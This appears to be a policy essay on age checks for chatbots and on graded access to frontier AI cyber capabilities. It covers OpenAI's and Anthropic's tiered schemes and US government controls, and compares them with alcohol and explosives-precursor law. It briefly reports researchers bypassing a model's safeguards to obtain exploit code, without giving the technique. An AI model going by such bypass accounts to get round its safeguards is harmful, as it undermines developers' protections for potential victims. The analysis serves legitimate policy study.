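All of these duties are harder to meet when the company can't see the customer. In a shop, the clerk looks at an identity card and hands it back. Online, users often have to send a picture of their card or face to a company they have never heard of. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that the GUARD Act would create "honeypots" of sensitive data for criminals, according to Roll Call. Its members would rather not do the checks, but the danger is real. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users through an outside customer-service firm, which had used such photos to review age disputes.

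Companies may also want to use the data themselves. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights worries most about smaller AI firms, which face less scrutiny than OpenAI and need money more. It notes that the privacy policy of Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, allowed the company to share data with advertising partners.

Online age checks also apply to more people than checks in shops. A shop assistant asks for proof only when a customer looks young, so a 50-year-old can buy wine without showing anything. A website can't see its customers, so a strict rule makes every adult prove their age. The proof may also link a person's legal name to private conversations about their health or marriage, while a wine shop has no comparable record.

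One way to protect the data collected in age checks is to restrict what companies may do with it. The GUARD Act would let them collect only the minimum needed, forbid them to sell or share it, and make them delete it when they no longer reasonably need it. A company that hired an outside firm to do the checks would remain liable. These protections are useful, but the bill sets no fixed deadline for deletion, and fining a company after a theft does not recover the data.

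A better reply is to have a third party that already knows a person's age confirm it. The GUARD Act would accept age information from a bank account, an app store or a phone's operating system, as long as it came from a verified identity document. In 2025 the European Commission published a design for an app that can prove a person is over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. With either method, the chatbot company could receive a "yes" without seeing the identity document. The main weakness is that a teenager can borrow a parent's phone, a kind of evasion familiar from alcohol law. The GUARD Act tries to limit this by forbidding companies to treat someone as an adult just because they share a device or internet address with one.

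OpenAI's age prediction is the closest equivalent to a shop assistant judging a customer's age by sight, because most adults never have to show a document. But OpenAI has to analyse how everyone uses the chatbot, which people may find more intrusive than showing a card once. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights supports age checks but wants outside auditors to test such systems.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls age verification an ineffective idea carried over from social media, and prefers to rely instead on parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The paper comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund. Ambrose's proposal would avoid collecting identity documents, but it depends on parents who have the time and skill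 to use the controls. Curl and Rozenshtein see an advantage in age rules that bind companies, because these rules also protect children whose parents don't protect them.

The privacy objection is strongest against uploaded documents and face scans. It is much weaker against a check that tells the chatbot company only that the user is an adult, although someone, usually a bank, an app store or a government, must still have seen the user's ID.

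## How access to frontier capabilities is graded today

An AI company may want to know more about a customer than their age. A model that finds flaws in software can help people who repair them and people who exploit them, and both groups may type the same request. Developers have therefore begun to ask customers who they are and what work they do before giving them full use of "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. Most of these schemes began in 2026, and most concern cybersecurity.

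### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its scheme as a pilot in February 2026. It had trained its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing passwords, and it used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. These safeguards also hindered honest security workers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone planning to fix them or to exploit them.

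OpenAI's pilot offered fewer refusals to security workers who proved their identity. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Everyone OpenAI approved still had to follow its usual rules, which banned stealing data, creating malware and testing other people's systems without permission.

Individuals apply online with a photograph of a government identity document, which the company Persona processes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reports that business teams apply through their OpenAI account representative. An identity document doesn't show whether someone works in security or how they will use the model, so OpenAI also monitors approved customers' use.

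In April OpenAI added further tiers to the programme and announced that it would extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), customers already in the programme could ask for a higher tier if they were willing to provide more proof of their work as defenders. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. American government agencies could not yet use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

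The version for GPT-5.5 followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels.

| Level | Who gets it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | General work under the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals when reviewing code, studying malware or checking that a repair works |
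| GPT-5.5-Cyber | At first, defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised simulated attacks, under stronger checks |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than ordinary GPT-5.5. It is not much more powerful, and OpenAI did not expect it to beat the ordinary model on every test. The access levels are unlike separate age limits for beer and spirits, because the model is about equally strong at each level and only the safeguards change.

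OpenAI illustrates the difference with two linked requests about a publicly known software flaw. The user first asks for a working demonstration of the flaw, to check that a fix worked. The default model refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that looks for affected software, while the Trusted Access version writes the demonstration. The user then asks the model to try the demonstration on a live system. The Trusted Access version declines and offers to plan a safe check of systems the user owns, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack and runs it successfully against a test system.

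The published example does not show the user proving that they have permission to test the live system. At the top level, OpenAI relies less on judging the request and more on vetting the person beforehand. A stolen account would therefore be valuable to a criminal, which is presumably why individuals who use the most permissive models have had to switch on extra account security since 1 June. Organisations can instead confirm that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

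### When OpenAI cannot see the user

The April announcement also warned that some customers might not get the permissive models on the same terms, including those with zero data retention, which means OpenAI keeps no record of their requests after answering them. The warning applies particularly to customers who reach the models through another company's platform, because OpenAI may then know less about the user, the system they are working on and their purpose.

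An attack can consist of many requests that each look harmless, such as questions about how a network is arranged, which software it runs, and how to write a small script. A monitor can't connect these requests unless it keeps records of them. When a customer signs up through an outside platform, OpenAI also has to rely on the platform's word about how carefully it checked that customer.

This is the clearest evidence so far on whether a developer will rely on a deployer's checks. OpenAI is reluctant to rely on them for its most sensitive capabilities. It also bars organisations with Trusted Access from using it to power products for their own customers, which fits this reading. But OpenAI wrote only that access "may come with limitations", so it could still choose to trust a platform that shared enough information.

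Anthropic went further in June, when it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It promised to delete these records after 30 days in almost all cases and not to train models on them. It wants the records to help it spot attacks spread over many requests and find harmless requests that its filters blocked by mistake.

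In late 2025, the same company let its business customers check the ages of younger users. The difference may lie in who a mistake harms. A deployer that misjudges a user's age usually puts that user most at risk, but if it mistakes a hacker for a legitimate user, the victims may be thousands of strangers, and the model's developer will share the blame.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic began with a much shorter access list than OpenAI. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to partners in Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and companies that provide critical software. Axios reported that month that about 40 organisations had access. By early June Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

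On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the partners who already had Mythos Preview. The two versions have the same underlying model and price but different safeguards.

Fable 5's filters, called classifiers, screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A Fable 5 user therefore gets much the same model as a Glasswing partner when drafting a contract, but a weaker one when asking it to probe a network.

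Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners. It planned a separate programme for biology, in which a few researchers from life science organisations would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's tiers therefore have no single order from less to more access, unlike alcohol age limits, under which anyone old enough to buy spirits may also buy beer.

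The filters were deliberately too broad at first. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, because it preferred to release early with crude filters than later with better ones. This slightly inconvenienced many ordinary users to limit a risk that came from very few people, as strict online age checks inconvenience adults.

### The executive order and the foreign-national directive

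On 2 June, a week before that launch, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

A developer that chose to take part could ask whether its model qualified. It would then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence for new models. It also directs officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

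Ten days later, on 12 June, the government turned to a compulsory power when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern.

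Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans. A restriction on some users thus became a ban on all of them. A shop that had to refuse anyone under 18 but could not check ages would likewise have to stop selling alcohol.

The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also causes more false alarms during routine coding.

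On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The same day OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI called this temporary and said it should not become the normal way to release a model (Associated Press, in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). For the next few days, the public could not use the version of Anthropic's model with more safeguards, even though chosen organisations could use the one with fewer.

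The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick dropped the export licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with officials on protocols for later releases and report malicious activity. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He was not using the word in its technical sense, which refers to whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

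### The "trusted partner" list

In July the debate shifted to who chose the trusted partners. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the government now decided which companies could use the latest models. A White House official replied that the White House did not approve releases by private companies. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) wrote that the partner lists of Project Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's similar group, now needed government approval, although the White House called participation voluntary.

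Both accounts could be literally true. Choosing which customers get a model early is different from approving its release, and the executive order provides for a joint choice of partners. But a developer that had just seen the government shut off a competitor's best model for more than two weeks might not feel free to refuse. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the programme as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, even though companies were confused about how it worked.

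The Trump administration's AI framework was supposed to settle such questions. An official said in August that it was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would begin to use it. After a White House meeting with large technology companies, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt cheaper open models.

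In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text of the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that most developers of open-source models had not seen it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported on 25 September that the government had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had finished examining them.

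### The rules in December 2026

The main published American rule in December 2026 is still the June executive order. Under it, a developer can release a frontier model without a federal licence and can choose whether to offer the government early access. Outsiders cannot tell exactly which models the order covers, because the threshold is classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

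The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have ended, but the government still has the power it used to impose them, and could use it on another model without first showing that the developer had broken a published rule. Day to day, though, most customers are affected more by the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, which decide whose identity to check and which requests to block.

The European Union has a more open arrangement for its own officials. The AI Act sets out the EU AI Office's powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, treats this contrast in openness as more important than government access itself, which is neither new nor necessarily improper. These powers cover inspection, however, and do not let officials choose a developer's first customers.

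### Toh and Jain's three tiers

Toh and Jain call the tiers AI for Learning, AI for Exploration and Full-Scale Frontier AI, and want public bodies rather than developers to run them. A developer would declare what its system is for and submit evidence that it is safe. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would then assign a tier and audit the declaration and the evidence. A standards organisation would publish common criteria for different countries to use.

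Each system gets a score of 1, 2 or 3 on each of four axes, and the rule that the strictest tier wins becomes:

T = max{T(C), T(A), T(D), T(S)}

Here C is capability, A is autonomy, D is the possible consequences in the field of use, and S is the declared use and safety record. To judge capability, a regulator would look at the computing power used in training, ordinary benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities. The tests for dangerous abilities would matter most at the border between Tiers 2 and 3.

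Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools, with a person confirming each use, and at level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3 it acts for long periods under delegated authority. At level 4 it can acquire resources, launch other agents or change how it runs. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

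Suppose a firm sells online shops an agent that runs on a model well below the frontier and finds and repairs flaws in their websites. In the basic version, the shop's owner approves each repair. In the other version, the agent works through the night and installs repairs by itself. The scores below are illustrative, since Toh and Jain give principles and some examples but no complete scoring table.

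| Axis | Owner approves each repair | Agent works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 3 |
| Field of use | 1 | 1 |
| Declared use and safety | 2 | 3 |
| Tier | 2 | 3 |

The two versions contain the same model. A shop owner could register and buy the basic one, but only vetted organisations could have access to the other, through an interface that recorded their use. The firm could not get its product into a lower tier by calling it a teaching aid, because a declared purpose can only raise a system's tier.

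In the example, an owner who clicks "approve" without reading has in effect turned the basic version into the autonomous one, but the regulator assigns the tier from what the firm offers and may never learn how people use it. Taking the highest score also makes the scheme lean towards strictness, because each axis a regulator adds can raise a system's tier but not lower it.

Toh and Jain's principle that access should narrow as risk grows can be written as X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous download by anyone. B is the broadest access a regulator should allow, and it increases with demonstrated safety. Toh and Jain put no numbers on B, so regulators would have to decide how much to narrow access as risk grows.

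The scheme might be much stricter than current practice. Fable 5 is a frontier model, so it would fall in Tier 3 and be limited to vetted organisations, but Anthropic had released it to hundreds of millions of people. Strong safeguards would give it the widest access that Tier 3 permits but would not move it to Tier 2. The proposal does not clearly stop a regulator from testing the model with its filters on, which could produce a more lenient result. Toh and Jain accept that restricting frontier systems concentrates them in fewer hands. They hope that a broad middle tier, and access for outside researchers and auditors, would reduce this problem.

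### Whom each scheme vets

These schemes differ in whether somebody examines the organisation that wants access, the individual who will type the requests, or both.

| Scheme | Who decides | Whom it vets |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | Both: individuals by identity document, teams through their company |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | Neither; filters examine each request |
| Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, later with the US government | The organisation |
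| Anthropic's planned biology access | Anthropic | Both: selected researchers at life science organisations |
| Directive of 12 June | US Commerce Department | The individual, by nationality |
| First release of GPT-5.6 Sol | US government and OpenAI | The organisation |
| Trusted partners under the executive order | US government and the developer | The organisation |
| Toh and Jain, Tier 1 | Regulator | Neither |
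| Toh and Jain, Tier 2 | Regulator | Both, more strictly as capability rises |
| Toh and Jain, Tier 3 | Regulator | The organisation, with a record of each user |

A developer that vets only organisations might approve a bank and let it decide which employees may log in. This is sensible where the employer knows its staff and which systems they may test. But the developer depends on the employer to notice a dishonest employee, and independent researchers may have no employer to vouch for them. Checking individuals lets these researchers in, but proof of identity doesn't show whose computers they have permission to attack.

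### The dispute over selective access

Some critics say the restrictions withhold abilities that anyone can find elsewhere, which is a strong objection to the directive of 12 June. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws described in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

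Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and an executive at the AI security company Corridor, also found no risks beyond those other public models pose when he reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product* (ABC News, 2026).

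The objection is weaker against the restrictions on Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. Even so, restricting it may only delay wider access to similar capabilities. OpenAI predicted in February that many developers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, some with open weights. RUSI notes that open models had nearly caught up on some cybersecurity tests, though closed models kept an advantage in the hardest work, and that an attacker's skill and tools also matter. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

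Supporters of selective access reply that if hospitals and software companies get a powerful model some months before criminals have anything similar, they can find and repair flaws while few people know how to exploit them. This works only if they make the repairs, and a small hospital may lack the staff to do so. The executive order partly addresses this problem by setting up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find flaws and distribute repairs.

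The tiers can also widen access. A developer with only one version of a model must be equally strict with everyone, and a cautious developer would refuse honest engineers along with criminals. Trusted Access lets OpenAI accept the engineers' requests. Without the tiers, OpenAI would be at least as likely to keep the full model inside the company as to release it to everyone, which is the alternative critics sometimes use for comparison.

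Companies that get early access may gain a commercial advantage. A security firm, for example, might find flaws that its competitors cannot. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which security companies can use the best tools. It also reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The developers profit too, since selective access lets them sell a capability they consider too dangerous for general sale.

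OpenAI has promised clear, objective criteria and more automated checks. Fouad Matin, one of its researchers, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. The promise is fairly convincing for the middle level of Trusted Access, where an individual can apply with an identity document, but less so for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI initially offered to a small group of partners.

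The charge of arbitrariness is most serious when the government draws up the list. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing company by company who could use the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." RUSI sees reasonable arguments for tiers, including vetting experts and controlling where they use a model, but it objects that people denied access do not know who set the limits, by what criteria, or how to challenge them. It also warns that without a common standard each developer must bargain with the government alone, and that a company already in dispute with officials has little power to refuse.

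One remedy would be to agree in advance on what counts as a serious problem. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started to draft a scale for rating methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It rates each method by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things.

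Such a scale would not help a company that the government left off its list of partners. An English pub that loses its licence can appeal to a magistrates' court, but the executive order includes the common disclaimer that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the United States.

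## Whether the case for split rules carries over to hosted AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic already give some customers more access to a model than others get. A law could go further and set separate conditions for deployers and end users, as alcohol law often does for selling and drinking. Shevlane (2022) briefly compared AI with alcohol in *Structured Access*, suggesting that a government that regulates how people use AI could also forbid developers from undermining those rules when they grant access, just as governments forbid shops from selling alcohol to underage customers.

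Shevlane did not take the comparison further. Put together from the evidence on alcohol and from what several authors have written about AI, the full argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some capabilities are safe in some people's hands and dangerous in others'.
2. The authorities can check a seller more cheaply than a user.
3. Supervised use is safer than unsupervised use.
4. A visible trait sorts users well enough.
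5. Some leakage between tiers is tolerable.

Therefore, deployers and end users should face separate conditions.

Each premise is at least partly true of alcohol. For hosted models, the premises about sellers and supervision hold fairly well, but the one about a visible trait does not. Whether leaks are tolerable depends on the kind of disaster a government fears.

### The same answer in different hands

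*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A student of vaccines needs to know this, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. It is impossible to tell from the question alone which of them is asking, and anyone can invent an explanation. The same is true of requests to find flaws in code.

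Wybitul would sort sensitive answers into categories and require different proof for each. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer as the model produced it and stop generating it if the user lacked the right credential.

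Wybitul accepts that some harmful projects may require only facts that harmless work also requires, so restricting those facts would burden a whole profession to slow down a few people. But he estimates that even in the worst case, a badly designed system that required verification for every question about pathogens, only about 0.85% of queries would be affected, based on Anthropic's data on how people use its models.

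That figure is reassuring about the total burden but shows little about who would bear it. Most people would never face the check, while a microbiology student might face it every day. This is a small nuisance if the student's university can vouch for them. A student in a country that issues no suitable certificate might lose access altogether. Wybitul would handle such cases with manual approval.

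Some capabilities are also dangerous no matter who uses them. If an AI agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, vetting its users does not help much, because careful users will lose files too. The developer has to fix the agent or withhold it.

Even where the premise is true, the reason is different from the one for alcohol. Age limits on alcohol mainly protect the buyer, though drunk drivers and fights harm other people, whereas limits on hacking or biology capabilities mainly protect strangers. A parent may reasonably let a 15-year-old have a glass of wine because the parent is responsible for the child, who bears most of the risk, but nobody is in a position to accept the risk of a cyberattack on behalf of a hospital's patients.

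The difference also affects who should face penalties. Legislators often spare young drinkers because the law exists to protect them. That reason doesn't apply to an adult who lies about their job to get access to a model that can break into hospital networks. The case for putting duties on the user is therefore stronger for dangerous capabilities than for alcohol. Age limits on companion chatbots are more like alcohol limits, since both mainly protect the user.

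### Checking the company instead of the customer

Only a few companies develop frontier models, and a single company can serve hundreds of millions of people, so inspecting the companies costs far less than inspecting their users. But this helps only if the companies can keep dangerous users out. One way to judge whether they can is to use Kraakman's four conditions for a useful gatekeeper, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applied to internet companies.

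Hosted models clearly meet the condition that ordinary penalties cannot deter the wrongdoer, at least for the worst misuse, because the attacker may be anonymous, live in a country that will not extradite them, or expect to die. The condition applies much less to a local business that misuses a model and can be sued by its victims.

AI companies may have their own reasons to prevent misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted access to their strongest cyber models before any law required it, since a disaster would hurt them badly. But they earn money from use, and most of the harm from misuse would fall on others. A small deployer may have no reputation to lose and too little money to pay for the damage.

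Whether companies can reliably prevent misuse depends on what alternatives users have, and *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) stresses this point for deliberate wrongdoers. A host can refuse service more precisely than a shop, because it can turn down one request and answer the next. But the refused customer can still try another host or download a model, so hosts are good gatekeepers for a capability only while few companies offer it.

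Hosted models partly meet the condition about the cost of detection. Software can screen requests far more cheaply than people can, and Wybitul estimates that a one-off identity check costs under $2 per user. Finding out what someone intends to do costs much more. Zittrain notes that Kraakman also counted the burdens on innocent third parties. For hosted models, these include delays, mistaken refusals and the loss of privacy when a company links people's names to their conversations.

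*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) objects more generally that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if, combined with direct liability for the wrongdoers, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. This depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. The article is about corporate wrongdoing, where the authorities can usually find the company and fine it. Direct liability works much less well against an unknown hacker abroad, so the objection has less force when applied to hosted AI models.

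A more awkward problem is that inspections would reveal less about a host than about a shop. A teenager's test purchase shows whether a shop obeys the age limit. An inspector could test a host by opening an account with a forged certificate or sending requests that the rules forbid, but could not send in a customer whose bad intentions are plain to see. The authorities can therefore check cheaply whether a company follows its procedures, but not whether those procedures keep dangerous people out.

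The law must also avoid penalizing companies for monitoring how their services are used. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory messages. In 1991 CompuServe, an early online service, escaped liability because the court believed the company could not screen what its users uploaded. Four years later another court held Prodigy, a competitor that had advertised its care, to a publisher's stricter standard, partly because it did screen its message boards. A 1996 statute displaced that ruling.

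Kraakman reports a similar argument by the law professor Jennifer Arlen. If a firm is liable for all its employees' misconduct, it may avoid investigating, because whatever it finds can help convict it. One solution is to make the firm liable only when it fails to take reasonable steps. Under such a rule, a company hosting an AI model would have to keep some records, look for abuse and act on the results. A host that did these things would be safer in court than one that deliberately kept no records.

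### Who supervises when a deployer stands in between?

A host's control over a model after release is the best reason to compare hosted access with drinking in a bar. But users often deal only with a deployer, never with the developer. Shevlane gives the example of a mathematics tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The deployer's program adds each pupil's question to the end of a template of sample questions and answers. In one sample, the tutor declines to answer a question about an American election. The deployer hopes the model will follow this pattern and stick to mathematics. OpenAI can see the templates, so in theory it could notice if the deployer turned the tutor into a general chatbot.

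In this arrangement, the deployer and the developer both supervise use, and each may assume that the other is watching. Each also has information the other lacks. The deployer knows that its users are pupils and what the tutor is for. The developer sees requests from thousands of deployers and may recognise a method of attack it has met elsewhere.

American pesticide law deals with this problem by specifying who must supervise. Dealers may sell the more dangerous "restricted use" pesticides only to certified applicators or people working under their direct supervision, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance *Requirements for Pesticide Dealers in Indian Country*. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, uncertified workers may use these pesticides only for the kinds of work their supervisor's certificate covers. An AI law could similarly make the deployer responsible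 for knowing its users and their purposes, and the developer responsible for spotting abuse across many deployers, so that neither could excuse itself by blaming the other.

The comparison with a bar is weakened because users can take a hosted model's answers away, even though the model itself stays on the premises like a drink in a Swedish bar. Closing an account comes too late once the user has copied a working attack program. Even bars supervise imperfectly, since hospital visits after assaults rose in Sweden at the age when people may first drink in bars.

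How much this matters depends on how long the user needs the model. An agent that spends three days exploring a company's network stops when the host closes the account. Someone whose laboratory work keeps failing will need to come back with more questions. Hosts can supervise both while the work is going on. A user who wants a single paragraph needs the model only once, so the host has to decide correctly before it answers.

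### Age, intent and competence

Age is about the easiest trait for a law to use, because a date of birth never changes, governments record it, and most people can prove it with a card. Intent is harder to use because it can change and there is no such record of it. For example, a person may open an account to learn about security and decide a year later to rob someone.

Providers can verify competence only partly. A certificate or a job at a laboratory is evidence of training, but skills go out of date. Although competence reduces the risk from carelessness, it also makes a malicious user more dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and he would presumably have passed any test of competence.

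Supporters of user checks can reply that age is a crude measure too. Some 17-year-olds would handle alcohol better than many adults, but lawmakers accept this because the two groups differ on average. A check on AI users likewise only needs to make misuse less likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that strict identity checks would deter malicious users, help researchers with a real need get access, and let companies cut off anyone who misused it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) would also have developers check an applicant's purpose. They would first decide which uses justify access to a dangerous capability, then find out whether the applicant's project is one of them. The paper compares this to "know your customer" rules, which require banks to find out who their customers are.

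Rules on explosives precursors show the limits of identity checks. These chemicals have ordinary uses, but people can also turn them into homemade bombs. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) examined EU rules under which some countries let members of the public buy them if the seller registered the sale. Investigators reportedly often found after an attack that the terrorists had registered under their real names, since people who planned to die had no reason to hide their identities. Some attackers had also obtained chemicals by falsely claiming to need them for work.

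An identity check mainly deters people who fear being caught later. That probably includes most hackers who work for money, but not someone planning a suicide attack. A stated profession is easier to fake than a birth date if the seller asks only once, but the lie is harder to keep up for months while a host compares the user's requests with that profession.

Monitoring can therefore reveal some of what a document cannot, but it also raises false alarms. Suppose a host has a million users, ten of whom intend serious harm. If its monitor flags nine of the ten and 1% of the honest users, it will flag about 10,000 honest people, or roughly 1,100 for every attacker it flags. The host cannot reasonably close all those accounts, but it could ask their owners for more proof or have staff review the most worrying cases.

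The comparison with alcohol is weakest in assuming that the seller can check whether a customer qualifies. A shop assistant can check a buyer's age in a few seconds, but the host of an AI model can only judge a user's intent and has to keep revising that judgment.

### How much leakage is tolerable?

No age limit on alcohol stops all underage drinking. Older friends buy alcohol for younger ones, and in Finland the health of some younger siblings seems to have suffered when an older sibling reached the legal age. A government can still think the limit worthwhile, because each teenager who drinks less is a gain regardless of what the others do.

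The same reasoning can fail for dangerous capabilities, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 100 people with bad intentions have access to a model, and that each has a 10% chance of using it to cause a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is each person's chance of success and n is the number of people. With p = 0.1 and n = 100, P is more than 99.99%, so a disaster is almost certain. Now suppose that access controls exclude 90 of the 100. Ten people remain, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

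The controls cut the expected number of disasters from ten to one. How much harm that prevents depends on whether later disasters add to the damage. If each does separate damage, as thefts from different companies do, the controls have prevented 90% of the harm. But if the first disaster does nearly all the damage, as an engineered pandemic might, the controls have reduced the danger by only about a third, because they have to prevent every disaster to prevent most of the harm. To get the chance of any disaster down to 10%, they would have to exclude 99 of the 100.

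The result also depends on how likely each person is to succeed.

| Each person's chance of success | Risk of at least one disaster with 100 people | Risk with 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.99% | 65% |
| 1% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |

In the bottom row, excluding 90 people reduces the risk by about 90%, even if the first disaster does all the damage. Leaks are therefore much easier to tolerate when an attack is difficult for other reasons. For example, Shevlane mentions that laboratories that make DNA to order have to screen those orders. A person who gets dangerous advice from a model would still have to get past this screening, which lowers the chance of success for each person who tries despite the access controls.

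The example may understate the risk, because people who can evade a check are probably more skilled than those it stops. If each of the remaining ten had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 89%. A whole group can also share one stolen or resold account. But a host that discovers the account can close it, whereas a shop cannot take back beer that an older cousin has passed on.

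If the remaining risk is too high, the developer should withhold the capability from all customers, including vetted ones, or try to remove it from the model. Wybitul warns that removal is hard because current methods may damage other abilities or merely hide the knowledge.

### A closer match than alcohol

The law on explosives precursors is a better guide than alcohol law to rules for dangerous AI capabilities, because it protects strangers and separates customers by purpose instead of age.

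Under the British rules set out in the Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* (updated August 2024), a member of the public needs a licence to buy a regulated precursor. The seller must check the licence against the customer's photo ID, confirm that the licence covers the substance, strength and amount, and record the sale on the back of the licence. Anyone who supplies an unlicensed member of the public can be imprisoned for up to two years.

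Business customers need no licence, but the seller must record their name and address, check their identity, ask what trade they are in and judge whether the chemical fits that trade. If the seller is unsure, they must refuse the sale and report it within 24 hours. The seller keeps the records for 18 months and repeats the checks on a regular customer after 18 months or when the orders change.

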